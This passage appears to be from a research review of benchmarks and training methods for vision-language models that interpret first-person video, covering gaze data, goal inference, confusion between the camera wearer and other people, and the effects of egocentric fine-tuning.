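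The questions are spatial, temporal or causal. Spatial questions are about where things are relative to the wearer's gaze, such as where the skillet is when she pours in the eggs. Temporal questions are about what she looked at before or after an action, such as fetching the soy sauce. Causal questions are about why she did something, such as shuffling a deck of cards. Only the causal questions are directly about intentions. The others are mostly about gaze, so a model without gaze data has to guess part of the answer.

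Peng and colleagues gave seven models nine frames from each clip, with and without gaze data. They supplied the gaze as coordinates, as a red circle on each frame, or as a heat map of where the wearer had looked. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL achieved the best results, using the heat map. People also saw the gaze points.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B without gaze (%) | With gaze (%) | People (%) |
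|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 57.1 | 64.3 | 80.7 |
| Temporal | 45.2 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Causal | 79.3 | 84.3 | 95.2 |
| Average | 60.5 | 66.3 | 83.8 |

The heat map raised six models' scores on the causal questions by 2 to 10 points. The seventh model, MiniCPM-o, went from 32.5% to 74.4%, but probably not because of gaze alone. Its score without gaze was less than half that of any other model, and its spatial score, which should depend most on gaze, rose by only 2.4 points. The new instructions may have helped it to answer properly.

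Most models did well on the causal questions even without gaze. Peng and colleagues think this is because the answer options are more detailed, which makes the right one easier to work out. If the question is why someone shuffled the cards during a game, "to ensure a fair game" is a good guess without any video. For EgoToM, Li and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the video. The reviewers of EgoGazeVQA checked other things, such as accuracy, relevance and difficulty.

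Models wouldn't need eye tracking if they could tell from the image where the wearer was looking. Peng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to estimate this and then gave it its own estimates as a heat map. The estimates raised its average score by 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 for measured gaze. They were most accurate on the Ego-Exo4D clips, where they helped half as much as measured gaze. Eye tracking therefore supplied information that this early-2025 model couldn't extract from the image.

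Another of their results makes the scores harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on about 500 questions from one cooking dataset and tested it on the questions from the other two datasets, without any gaze data. Its average score rose from 54.0% to 69.5%, and its spatial score from 40.4% to 67.7%. The model may have learned to predict where people look. It may also have learned how the right answers tend to be worded, since the same family of models had written all of them, in which case the test partly measures something unrelated to the wearer.

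Gaze can also mislead a model, because the eyes jump to things that have nothing to do with the task. Peng and colleagues found that gaze data didn't help when the wearer was moving a lot. It is also risky to show a model only what the wearer is looking at, since a cook looking at a pan may want the salt beside it.

*GazeLens for Efficient Egocentric Video Question Answering* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of giving gaze data to a model small enough for smart glasses. A method that cropped each frame to the area around the gaze point averaged 39.3% on questions about past, present and upcoming events. The paper's own method, which also keeps a summary of the surroundings, averaged 53.9%. The two methods also choose frames differently, so the summary may not account for the whole difference.

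Gaze may also be useful during training. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), most of the models trained to attend to where people look were 7–9% better at predicting future activity in an egocentric dataset they hadn't trained on.

### What newer models might score

Most of these results are old by AI standards. The EgoToM scores from Li and colleagues come mainly from 2024 models, and the best models on WAGIBench and EgoGazeVQA date from early 2025. EgoIntent's leading models are from 2026. None of the four original studies tested any model from the Claude, GPT-5 or GPT-6 families.

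*EgoActionBench* (November 2026) provides the closest evidence about current models. It tests how well models describe the actions in first-person video and when they happen. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.6, compared with 83.0 for human experts. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open-weight model on EgoIntent, scored 33.2. GPT-6 Astra would therefore probably also do much better than Qwen3-VL-32B on EgoIntent, though it is hard to guess how it would compare with people there.

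EgoActionBench tests whether models recognize actions and objects, not whether they infer goals. But a model that mistakes what a hand is doing will often misjudge the goal too, and GPT-6 Astra still made many such mistakes. It scored 67.4 for naming the action and 74.5 for naming the objects, while experts scored about 91 on both. The model also helped annotate the test, although people checked the annotations against the videos. Scenes with several people add another difficulty, and *EgoGapBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick out the action appropriate for the wearer.

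### Who decides the right answer

Scores on all of these tests measure how well a model's answers match an answer key. None of the keys includes what wearers who weren't following a script said they were trying to do.

GPT-4 Turbo produced the answer key for EgoToM by working backwards from what the wearer did next. The test is supposed to measure this same kind of inference, but GPT-4 Turbo made it with hindsight. As with preferences, other explanations may fit the same behaviour. In the example Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo to follow, someone picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle. According to the example, she believed the thread was too thick for the needle's eye, but she may have thought that the end was frayed or that the thread was too long.

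Inferring a goal from later events can also give the wrong answer. If a woman is walking to the fridge for milk when the doorbell rings, the later narrations would show that she went to the door, although she wanted milk at the chosen moment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can hold several beliefs at once and that a single right answer is sometimes too rigid. They suggest also comparing a model's choices with the range of answers people give.

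WAGIBench avoids this problem because the researchers chose each goal before filming, but the participants were following instructions and didn't really have those goals. The researchers also kept recordings only if raters agreed that they were good quality and followed the script. People in ordinary life don't try to make their goals visible, so their goals are probably harder to infer.

Even when the goal is scripted, more than one answer can be reasonable. In one recording, someone draws a vase, and the scripted goal is to search for images of vases and flowers. Every person who answered the question chose drawing tutorials instead. Their answer was reasonable but was marked wrong, so they scored zero while the models averaged 75%.

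The EgoIntent annotators wrote their answers after watching the videos, including what happened next. Three reviewers who hadn't taken part then checked 756 of the steps and approved 95.8%, and the researchers corrected the rest. This shows that onlookers can agree, which is probably good enough for simple actions, such as reaching for noodles, but is weaker evidence about the wearer's purpose. In one clip, the wearer picks up a small picture frame, and the annotators wrote that the purpose was to organise items on the floor. The wearer might instead have been looking for something underneath it or deciding whether to keep it.

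EgoGazeVQA's answer key is the least convincing because a model wrote it and people only reviewed it. One published example asks why the wearer used an Allen wrench on an axle nut after trying a regular wrench. The key's answer, that a nearby bicycle was distracting, doesn't explain the choice of tool.

Researchers could do better by interrupting camera wearers at random moments and asking what they are about to do and why. The answers wouldn't be perfect, but they would expose mistakes that models and onlookers share, which current tests can't detect. For example, the person with the picture frame might say she was checking the back for a date, but a model that gave this answer would lose marks on EgoIntent.

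## Seeing from a viewpoint and reasoning from it

The wearer's hands are visible in much of the footage behind these tests. A model can recognize from two hands at the bottom of the frame that the wearer is shuffling cards, just as it could recognize the action in a photograph of a stranger's hands. This only requires interpreting an image taken from a viewpoint. To reason from that viewpoint, the model must also infer what someone in that position could do next, given where they are and what everyone else is already doing.

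The difference shows when the wearer's body is out of the frame and someone else's is in it. Suppose the woman with the head camera stands at her kitchen counter with her hands at her sides while her guest fills the kettle. A model asked for her next action could sensibly suggest getting out the cups. If it suggests "fill the kettle", it has recognised what is happening but assigned the guest's action to her.

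Some tests of first-person thinking don't separate these two abilities. *EgoThink* (Cheng, Guo et al., 2023) pairs 700 images from Ego4D with questions such as "What am I doing?" In one image, GPT-4V mistook the camera wearer's chopsticks for tongs. That is a failure to recognise an object, and a model could answer correctly without considering whose hand was holding them. Cheng and colleagues also discarded images that didn't look egocentric, which removed many whose viewpoint would have been hard to identify.

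*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) came closer by asking what the wearer should do. Each of its 1,853 questions pairs a clip from Ego4D with five possible next actions. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the best choice is to get to dry ground first instead of stepping straight in or moving away. People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time. Most of the models' errors came from misjudging what was appropriate, not from misperceiving the scene. But the options are generally things the wearer could do, so a model rarely has to reject an action because someone else would be the one to do it.

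### The view from behind home plate

*EgoGapBench* uses ordinary photographs that show no hands or feet belonging to the person behind the camera. The model has to imagine being there and choose the most appropriate action it could take immediately, without moving to another place. One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The options are, in short:

- Lean forward behind the plate to judge the pitch, as the umpire.
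- Hold the bat ready, as the batter.
- Crouch with a glove to receive the ball, as the catcher.
- Watch the batter from deep in the grass, as an outfielder.

The umpire's action is the right one. Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, chose the batter's.

The picture already shows a batter and a catcher, and a game has only one of each at a time, so copying either is clearly wrong. In a kitchen, by contrast, two people could both reasonably chop vegetables. The designers call actions like batting and catching singleton actions, and they built the benchmark around them so that each question would have one defensible answer. The outfielder's action is a different test, because it suits the game but nobody could do it from behind the plate.

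The benchmark has 1,000 questions based on 440 photographs. Every question has two wrong options that copy people in the scene, and 382 questions also have one that is impossible from the viewpoint. The right answer is an active step in 650 questions and a passive one, such as watching or listening, in the other 350.

| | All questions (%) | Active answer (%) | Passive answer (%) | Share of errors that copied someone (%) |
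|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 94.5 | 93.2 | 97.1 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 66.1 | 50.9 | 94.3 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 58.3 | 40.9 | 90.6 | 77 |
| Gemma 4 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 84.6 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.2 | 27.8 | 60.3 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 45.7 | 92 |
| Guessing | 30.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 67 |

The last column covers only the questions with four options. In these questions, two of the three wrong options copy another person's action, so random errors would be copies 67% of the time. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash copied far more often than that. GPT-5.4 did not when it used more reasoning, so it showed no particular tendency to copy in its remaining errors. It still chose the right active step only about half the time.

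GPT-5.4 nearly matched the human annotator on questions where the right answer was passive. These questions may be easier because watching is a safe choice for anyone with no obvious role in the scene. In the active questions, a model has to work out what the role is.

The human score comes from one person who answered 200 questions, so it shows that the task is possible but not how well people do in general. The designers also kept only the answers on which two annotators agreed, which excluded about 23% of the 2,291 candidates. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, is from March 2026, and it gained almost eight points from more reasoning alone. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

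### Did the models understand the task?

Whoever took the baseball photograph was presumably busy taking it, perhaps from the stands. The model is meant to answer as if it had a role that fits the viewpoint, and some wrong answers may come from misunderstanding this. For example, a model might answer as if it could choose any role in the scene.

When the designers added an instruction not to choose an action that another person was performing, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 70.6% and Qwen3.5's from 29.0% to 57.1%. InternVL2.5, the weakest of the five open models, reached only 24.7% with the same instruction.

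The instruction also makes the viewpoint less important. In a three-option question, both wrong answers copy someone, so a model could eliminate them without considering where the camera was. Gemma 4 still got only 77.2% of those questions right, so it must have sometimes failed to match an option to the person performing it or failed to follow the instruction.

*MindPower* (2025) also uses words to distinguish self from others. It tells the model that it is a helpful robot, and a second model judges whether the first model's reasoning starts from the robot's own perspective or only from the surroundings. This may be practical for a robot, but it gives the model part of the distinction that *EgoGapBench* is meant to test.

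Even a perfect score on the benchmark wouldn't prove that a model treated the viewpoint as its own. It could infer from the angle of the photograph that the camera is where an umpire would stand, then recall what umpires do. Geometry alone can solve the first step. *Who Is Ego?* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a first-person image and an outside image of the same moment and finds who is carrying the first-person camera. It estimates the camera's position in three dimensions and looks for the person there.

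The basic version, without any training on this task, found the right person 78.0% of the time on an existing test, compared with 52.9% for a system trained on that test's data. A trained version beat GPT-6 Astra by more than 21 points on a broader test that includes robots, animals and drones. But the system has no information about what the person it finds might want or do.

Inferring intentions from evidence may be enough for an assistant in a pair of glasses. It has to keep track of which actions are open to the woman in the kitchen and which are open to her guest, but it doesn't have to imagine being the woman.

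### Why egocentric training lowered the scores

If egocentric video teaches models to reason from a viewpoint, training on it should improve their scores on *EgoGapBench*. To test this, the benchmark's designers fine-tuned five small open models on 5,272 examples from EgoIT-99K, a set of questions and answers about egocentric footage. The examples came from seven of the set's sources, including Ego4D. In a separate experiment, the designers fine-tuned the same models on questions from the benchmark, with photographs that were not in the test.

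| Model | Before training (%) | After EgoIT-99K (%) | After the benchmark's own examples (%) | EgoThink before EgoIT-99K (out of 100) | EgoThink after EgoIT-99K (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 51.7 | 18.4 | 56.9 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.6 | 23.8 | 54.1 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 24.1 | 21.7 | 41.3 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 16.1 | 9.9 | 38.6 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
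| Average | 29.9 | 18.2 | 53.2 | 60.6 | 60.3 |

Training on EgoIT-99K lowered accuracy in all five models. The reported average drop of 33.9% is relative to each model's starting score. Average accuracy fell by 11.7 percentage points, and more than half of that came from Gemma 4, the only model that scored above chance before training. The other four started below chance and fell further, so the clearest evidence that training destroyed a useful ability comes from Gemma 4 alone. Scores on EgoThink hardly changed.

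The designers suggest that training on egocentric footage encourages models to rely on the wearer's visible body. In such footage, a model can often tell what the wearer is doing by finding a pair of hands and describing what they do. In the baseball photograph, this habit would lead it to the batter, because the umpire's hands aren't visible.

They support this with two tests. In one, they turned images from EgoThink upside down and asked what the wearer was doing. The answers stayed nearly the same, although nobody could have had such a view. They give no figures, and the result is hard to interpret because a person who saw an upside-down picture of hands chopping an onion would also say that the wearer was chopping an onion. The test shows that visible hands are enough to answer the question, but it doesn't show that a model can't reason from a viewpoint when it needs to.

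The other test used 543 EgoNormia questions about scenes that included someone besides the camera wearer. The designers replaced the fifth option, "none of the above", with an action from the same scene that wasn't the wearer's. As a control, they replaced it with an action from another video chosen at random.

| Fifth option | GPT-4o: correct (%) | GPT-4o: chose it (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: correct (%) | Gemini 3 Flash: chose it (%) |
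|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 56.7 | 11.0 | 66.9 | 2.6 |
| Action from another video | 57.5 | 10.1 | 62.6 | 9.8 |
| Action from the same scene | 42.4 | 35.0 | 32.4 | 51.6 |

The models were clearly prone to choosing the action from the same scene. However, an action from a random video often makes no sense in the setting, so the models may simply have chosen an option that fitted the setting. A better control would be an action that suits the scene but nobody is performing. Some of the copied actions may also have been reasonable. If one person in a workshop is sanding a table, the wearer could often help by sanding it too.

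This test also used real egocentric footage, where the wearer's hands are often visible, so it is good evidence that other people's actions can distract models but weaker evidence that missing hands are the cause.

Narrow fine-tuning could also explain the drop after training on EgoIT-99K. Thousands of questions about what is happening in a video, whether first-person or third-person, might teach a model to favour any option that describes something visible. The training might also have made the models worse at following instructions or giving answers in the required format. Their steady EgoThink scores suggest that they did not lose visual understanding in general, but EgoThink accepts answers in the model's own words, so it could miss a problem with multiple-choice questions.

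The designers could distinguish these explanations by training the same models on an equal number of similar questions about third-person video. If accuracy fell just as much, the first-person viewpoint wouldn't be the cause. It would also help to know which wrong options the models chose after the egocentric training, but the paper reports this only for the untrained models and those trained on the benchmark's own examples. So far, the experiment shows that a modest amount of egocentric training doesn't automatically teach this skill, but not that such training generally harms it.

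Training on the benchmark's examples raised Qwen3.5's accuracy to 75.2%, although it got only 63.4% of the active questions right. The published counts imply that this training used about 168 questions. A 46-point gain from so few questions suggests that Qwen3.5 already had much of the necessary knowledge and mainly learned what the task required.

The model may have learned little about its own position. On the four-option questions, the share of its answers that copied someone else's action fell from 69.4% before training to 14.9% afterwards, but the share that were impossible from the viewpoint rose from 6.3% to 23.0%. It had learned to reject what other people were doing, which doesn't help it recognise, for example, that an umpire isn't in the outfield.

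### Mixing up the wearer with other people

Models also confuse the camera wearer with other people in ordinary egocentric video. *Ego-Grounding for Personalized Question-Answering in Egocentric Videos* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,012 questions about 541 videos, many of them about which objects belong to the wearer. In one video, the wearer cleans their hands with a red rag and leaves it on a steering wheel. Every model tested could identify the wearer's rag while it was in view. Later, when that rag was out of sight and another person appeared with a similar one, all the models answered incorrectly.

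When GPT-5 answered in its own words, it got 46.1% of the questions right, compared with 84.7% for two students who answered a sample of 300. Memory is part of the problem, since showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the relevant moments raised its accuracy on questions about earlier events from 40.3% to 51.5%. But people got 85.0% of these questions right, so there are other difficulties besides finding the right moment. The word "I" didn't seem to cause the errors, because replacing it with "the camera wearer" changed the scores of three open models by less than two points.

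Telling people apart is even harder when they work together. *IndEgo* (2025) includes recordings of pairs of workers doing industrial tasks, such as disassembling a machine. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was 35.2% accurate at distinguishing the wearer's actions from the coworker's and identifying their roles. The model is old, but the task is close to what an assistant would face in a shared kitchen or workshop.

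These mistakes could affect what an assistant infers about goals and preferences. If the guest keeps reaching for the tea and the assistant attributes those reaches to the woman wearing the camera, it may conclude that she prefers tea. Better inverse planning wouldn't correct this, because the inference would still be based on the wrong person's actions. *EgoGapBench* tests whether a model copies another person's action. It doesn't directly measure confusion about goals, which it leaves to future work.

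### Comparing first- and third-person questions

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on first-person and third-person questions. On average, the models scored 40.1 percentage points below people on the first-person questions and 26.4 points below them on the third-person ones. The two sets of questions test different skills, so the larger first-person gap doesn't by itself show that models reason worse from a first-person viewpoint.

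The benchmark uses recordings of three AI agents playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The agents have to make something together, such as a boat, and in 15 of the 35 tasks one of them secretly tries to delay the others. For the 1,050 first-person questions, the model takes the role of one agent partway through the task and has to identify which materials or tools that agent or another one has. For the 175 third-person questions, the model gets a recording of the whole task and has to identify what the group was trying to make, who made a particular item, or what one of the agents did.

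The first-person questions therefore depend heavily on arithmetic. If an agent has 12 planks and uses four to make a crafting table, it has eight left, but models often answered 12. They also counted three logs for an agent that set out to collect three, even when the game reported only two. By contrast, one type of third-person question requires only the final goal, and Qwen2.5-VL answered all 35 of these correctly.

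The first-person questions and the third-person recording also contain different information. The questions give the model a few screenshots, the conversation so far and the game's feedback on its own agent's actions. The recording has subtitles with feedback on everyone's actions. A model might do better with the recording because it contains more of the answer.

The two averages are also calculated differently. The first-person figure includes only runs with step-by-step reasoning, while the third-person figure combines runs with and without it and includes some different models. For the five models that took both tests with step-by-step reasoning, the gaps are 37.1 and 16.0 points. So the calculation method doesn't explain the difference, which could still come from the questions, the information or the viewpoint.

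To isolate the effect of viewpoint, researchers have to ask the same question about the same event and change only the camera. *IndEgo* does this for spotting mistakes at work. On 15 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 41.1 with first-person video and 41.6 with video from an outside camera, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed mistakes and false alarms. On ten tasks in another comparison, it scored 43 with first-person video, 39 with outside video and 44 with both. The outside camera helped most when something blocked the first-person camera's view or the mistake happened out of frame.

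Having both views may help little because models have trouble combining them. *EgoExoBench* (2025) tested models with more than 7,300 questions and found that those that did well with a single view struggled to connect the two.

*EgoExoMem* (2026) compared first-person and outside video using the same number of frames. First-person video was better for questions about directions relative to the wearer, and outside video was better for questions about where someone was at a given moment. The choice of view made no significant difference for questions about the order of events. A fair version of the comparison in SoMi-ToM would likewise test models on the group's goal from both viewpoints, at the same point in the task and with the same written information.

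## What changes when vision-language models are trained on first-person video

Tests such as IndEgo change the camera and keep the model fixed, so they can't show what the model would have learned from different footage. Researchers have to change the training footage to find that out.

### What a fair comparison needs

The best material is video of the same activities filmed by both head-mounted and outside cameras, as in Ego-Exo4D. One copy of a model would train on the head-camera footage and an identical copy on footage from only one of the outside cameras, so that both got the same amount of video. Both would also get the same narrations. Researchers would then show both copies clips from each view and ask about the goals, beliefs and plans of people neither copy had seen before.

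Suppose the model answers 50% of these questions correctly on both head-camera and outside clips before the training. If each copy then rises to 60% only on the kind of clip it was trained on, each has adapted to that kind of picture. If the head-camera copy reaches 60% on both kinds of clip and the other copy reaches 55% on both, the head-camera copy has probably learned more about people from its footage.

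*HumanScale* compared human video with robot data using the same number of hours of each, so comparisons with matched hours are practical. But most studies of first-person training don't train a second copy of the model on video from another viewpoint. They only compare the model before and after training, which can show that the training helped but not whether the first-person viewpoint was the reason.

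### Three models, before and after

Three projects from 2025 fine-tuned open multimodal models on questions about egocentric video. Vinod, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *EgoVLM*, used about 27,000 questions on 7,000 clips. For each question, their model wrote six answers. An answer earned a point for following the required format and, on most questions, another for being correct. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

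advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward has no term for viewpoint, so it strengthens whatever leads to the expected answer. That could be a better understanding of the camera wearer or a better sense of how correct answers are usually worded.

Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *EgoThinker*. They gathered 13 million egocentric clips, had language models write five million questions and answers about them, and fine-tuned their model on a mixture of about 1.5 million examples. Kulkarni and Fazli (2025) used only 52,000 examples in *EgoVITA*. Their model writes a plan of what the camera wearer will do, checks it as an outside observer might, and then answers.

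| Model | Starting model | EgoSchema (%) | EgoPlan (%) | MVBench, third-person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoVLM | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.4 → 73.7 | 32.9 → 33.8 | 66.9 → 66.5 |
| EgoThinker | Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.3 → 67.6 | 38.3 → 47.1 | 68.2 → 70.0 |
| EgoThinker, retested by Kulkarni and Fazli | Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.2 → 68.2 | 32.5 → 34.1 | not reported |
| EgoVITA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.2 → 67.9 | 32.5 → 34.6 | not reported |
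| EgoVITA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | not reported | 30.2 → 32.9 | 65.2 → 66.8 |

Guessing would score 20% on EgoSchema and 25% on EgoPlan. On EgoSchema, EgoVLM came close to the human score, which Zamani and Ziaeetabar put at about 76%. On EgoPlan, it gained 0.9 points, or about 30 of 3,355 questions, which could be chance. Vinod and colleagues found a larger improvement on EgoPlan without any training. Giving the original model its frames as separate, numbered images instead of as a video raised its score to 38.7%. Training on EgoIT-99K, the collection that supplied EgoVLM's training questions, lowered models' scores on EgoGapBench.

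EgoThinker gained 8.8 points on EgoPlan in its developers' test but only 1.6 in Kulkarni and Fazli's retest. Kulkarni and Fazli were comparing it with their own model, and they may have prepared the videos or instructions differently. The starting model's score also differed, at 38.3% in one paper and 32.5% in the other. That difference is larger than every EgoPlan gain in the table except the one Pei and colleagues reported, so it is hard to tell which training works best by comparing scores from different papers.

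First-person training can also weaken a model's other skills. After ordinary fine-tuning on Kulkarni and Fazli's data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MVBench fell from 65.2% to 63.2%, and InternVL-3.5's fell from 71.4% to 68.2%. In their retest of EgoThinker, accuracy on questions about documents dropped from 79.5% to 69.0%. EgoVITA kept its third-person skills partly because its training included some third-person video, so its gains don't come from first-person footage alone.

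One experiment with EgoVITA compared two versions trained on the same first-person video with different rewards. The first version earned a reward when the actions in its plan matched the current frame, and the second when they matched any of the next 16 frames. Compared with the starting model, the first gained 1.0 point on EgoPlan and the second gained 2.7. On EgoBlind, a test of visual help for blind people, they gained 4.1 and 7.7. Since the footage was the same, the second version's extra gains came from having to predict what would happen next. Third-person video might offer the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test this.

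### Which of these tests measure intention

EgoPlan states the wearer's goal in the question, so the model has to choose the next step but doesn't have to infer the goal. In one example, the wearer has opened the fridge and wants to add spice to a paste, and the correct next step is to pick up the spice bottle. Choosing an action for a known goal is planning, the predictive half of inverse planning.

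EgoSchema comes closer, because some of its questions ask what the wearer was trying to achieve over three minutes of video. However, the wrong options are often different activities, so a model can answer correctly just by recognising the activity. In one clip, the wearer moves furniture out of the way to clean the floor. EgoVLM missed the mop, so it answered that she was rearranging the furniture. MVBench mostly tests perception, such as counting objects or judging which way something moves, so a model could understand people better without scoring higher on it.

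The questions in EgoToM and WAGIBench are more directly about goals, but none of the three papers includes either benchmark in its main results. Liu and colleagues raised two models' scores on EgoToM, but not by changing the training footage. An inexpensive first step would be to test EgoVLM and its starting model on the belief questions from Li and colleagues, leaving out any whose clips also appear in the training data.

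Other results from Pei and colleagues suggest that a model that sees hands better doesn't necessarily understand the purpose of an activity better. After the main fine-tuning, they trained EgoThinker on 70,000 examples of locating hands, objects and moments in a video. Its accuracy at locating hands and objects rose from 64.4% to 80.3%, but its score on a smaller set of EgoSchema questions barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.8%. The extra training did help on tests of fine details, such as telling apart similar clips from the same video.

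It is also unclear how much of what these models learned came from the footage. The language models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote EgoThinker's questions and explanations from captions, and a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the sample reasoning for EgoVITA. Anything in this material about why people act as they do could come from the larger models' training. Kulkarni and Fazli tested this by training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B on examples it had written itself. Its gain on EgoPlan fell from 1.3 points to 0.4, and its gain on EgoBlind fell from 3.5 to 1.8.

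Practice with a question format can also raise scores. *EgoTools* (2026) used 184,679 training examples to raise Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 50.0% to 60.9% on questions about tool use in videos the model hadn't seen. Some of the other training examples had the same format as the questions in EgoPlan and EgoThink, so a gain on those two tests could come from practice with the format. *EgoTools* therefore limits its main claim to tool use.

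### How much the viewpoint itself matters

If first-person footage taught models something unique, third-person video would be a poor substitute. Researchers have been making it a better one for years.

Egocentric datasets were small in 2021, so developers usually pretrained on third-person video and accepted some loss of accuracy. *Ego-Exo* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reduced that loss by using first-person clues in about 300,000 third-person clips. Existing programs estimated how closely each clip resembled egocentric video, which objects it showed and where hands were touching things, and the model was trained to predict these estimates as well as the action. After further training on egocentric clips, it scored 3.26 points higher in mean average precision at recognising activities in the Charades-Ego dataset than a model with ordinary third-person pretraining. Third-person video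 evidently contains some of what makes first-person video useful, such as a close view of hands and objects.

*Exo2Ego* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) used matching head-camera and outside footage from Ego-Exo4D. Separate parts of the model process the two views. The model learns to convert its representation of the head-camera view into its representation of the outside view, and is trained so that converting it back returns the original. Training also pulls the converted representations towards those from real outside footage. When this was left out, the model's average score on a set of egocentric tests fell from 55.6 to 51.4. Learning how an action looks from outside therefore seems to help a model interpret it from the wearer's position.

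The same paper contains an experiment that is closer to a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of one model, VideoLLaMA2, on different combinations of data:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Average on egocentric tests |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person | Third-person | 38.9 |
| Third-person | Both | 41.2 |
| First-person | Both | 48.7 |
| First-person | First-person | 49.1 |

Changing only the pretraining (the middle two rows) added 7.5 points. But the two kinds of footage came from different datasets showing different activities. All the tests also used first-person video, and several took their clips from Ego4D, which supplied the first-person pretraining video, so a model that had merely adapted to head-camera pictures would show the same pattern. The tests covered recognition, memory, navigation and planning, and none focused on hidden goals or beliefs.

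V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the best-known model that anticipates first-person actions after training mostly on other video. It learns without labels by predicting the hidden parts of a video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) describes its training material as one egocentric dataset, three third-person datasets and a set of images, with more than 1.73 million hours of video. Its developers tested it on EPIC-Kitchens-100, which contains head-camera footage of people in their kitchens. The correct next action was among the model's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, a record when they published it. They had trained a small additional predictor on kitchen footage, so the result depended on some first-person training.

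The "third-person" label may also be misleading. One of the three datasets, HowTo100M, consists of instructional videos from the web, which often show the filmer's own hands. Pei and colleagues ran a classifier on 30 million clips from parts of HowTo100M, and it labelled 12 million of them egocentric. The classifier was about 92% accurate on human-labelled clips, so even allowing for errors, V-JEPA 2 was probably trained on a lot of video that resembles first-person footage. Its success shows that developers don't need to deliberately collect head-camera footage for every such skill, but it is weaker evidence that the viewpoint is irrelevant.

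A model can predict an action without inferring its purpose. It may learn that people who open a kettle usually fill it, and correctly predict that someone will do so whether they want coffee or a hot-water bottle.

*EgoExo-WM* (2026) converts third-person video into synthetic first-person clips and combines them with real ones to train a model that predicts what a person will see. A converter like this could supply matching first-person views of activities filmed only from outside, which would make a fair comparison easier. But it would have to fill in whatever the outside camera couldn't see. If the cupboard door hides the shelf, the synthetic clip may be wrong about whether the coffee is there, and a view of that shelf is the main thing a real head camera would have added.

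### Why models learn "jar" before "open"

Models trained on millions of first-person clips can still be poor at telling what the hands are doing. Zamani and Ziaeetabar report that LaViLa, an early model that learned to match Ego4D clips with descriptions, chose the right noun 74.3% of the time but the right verb only 46.6%.

Those figures come from EgoHOIBench, a test that Xu, Wang and colleagues built from Ego4D (*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Truly Understand Hand-Object Interactions?*, 2024). A model sees a short clip and must pick the correct description from several that differ by one word. If the camera wearer is shaking a frying pan, a wrong option might be that she is hanging it up.

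Verbs are important for inferring intentions because people handle the same object for different reasons. Suppose a woman handling a jar is equally likely to be making coffee or tidying up. If she is making coffee, there is a 90% chance that she is taking the jar off the shelf and a 10% chance that she is putting it back. If she is tidying up, the chances are reversed. A model that recognises that she is taking the jar off the shelf can be 90% sure she is making coffee, while a model that recognises only the jar can be just 50% sure.

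The shortcut comes from how models such as LaViLa learn. During training, the model gives a score to each possible pairing of a clip and a description. For one clip, the probability of the right description is:

P(right) = exp(s) ÷ (exp(s) + Σ exp(s′))

Here s is the score of the right description, and the sum runs over the scores s′ of the wrong ones. Training rewards a high probability for the right description. The wrong descriptions usually belong to other clips, so they tend to mention other objects. A model that ignores verbs could give a score of 5 when the noun fits the clip and 0 when it doesn't. If the right description is "opens the jar" and the three wrong ones are about grass, an apple and an egg, this model gives the right one a probability of 98%. Because that is already high, training does little to teach the model what opening looks like.

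Adding "closes the jar" to the wrong descriptions lowers the probability to about 50%, and the model can raise it again only by learning the verb. Wrong options of this kind are called hard negatives. Xu and colleagues had a language model write them by changing one noun or verb in each description, then continued training LaViLa and two similar models. LaViLa's accuracy on verbs rose by 34.0 percentage points. Its accuracy at getting both the verb and the noun right rose by 26.3 points. (EgoVLP, one of the other models, had learned from even less helpful material. Its original training treated "opens a drawer" and "closes a drawer" as matching descriptions because they share a noun.)

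The training clips came from the same collection these models had already used, so the improvement came mainly from harder wrong answers. Adding similar first-person video with the same easy wrong answers might not have fixed the problem. The shortcut probably isn't specific to first-person video, since researchers had already used verb-focused hard negatives for third-person clips.

Part of the 34-point gain comes from how the test was built, because Xu and colleagues made its wrong options in nearly the same way as the hard negatives. LaViLa also improved on other tests, though by less. On ActionBench, which asks a model to distinguish actions from their opposites, such as picking something up and putting it down, its score rose from 79.9% to 91.2%, close to the human score of 92.0%. On two sets of kitchen and cooking videos, it gained 3 to 5 points.

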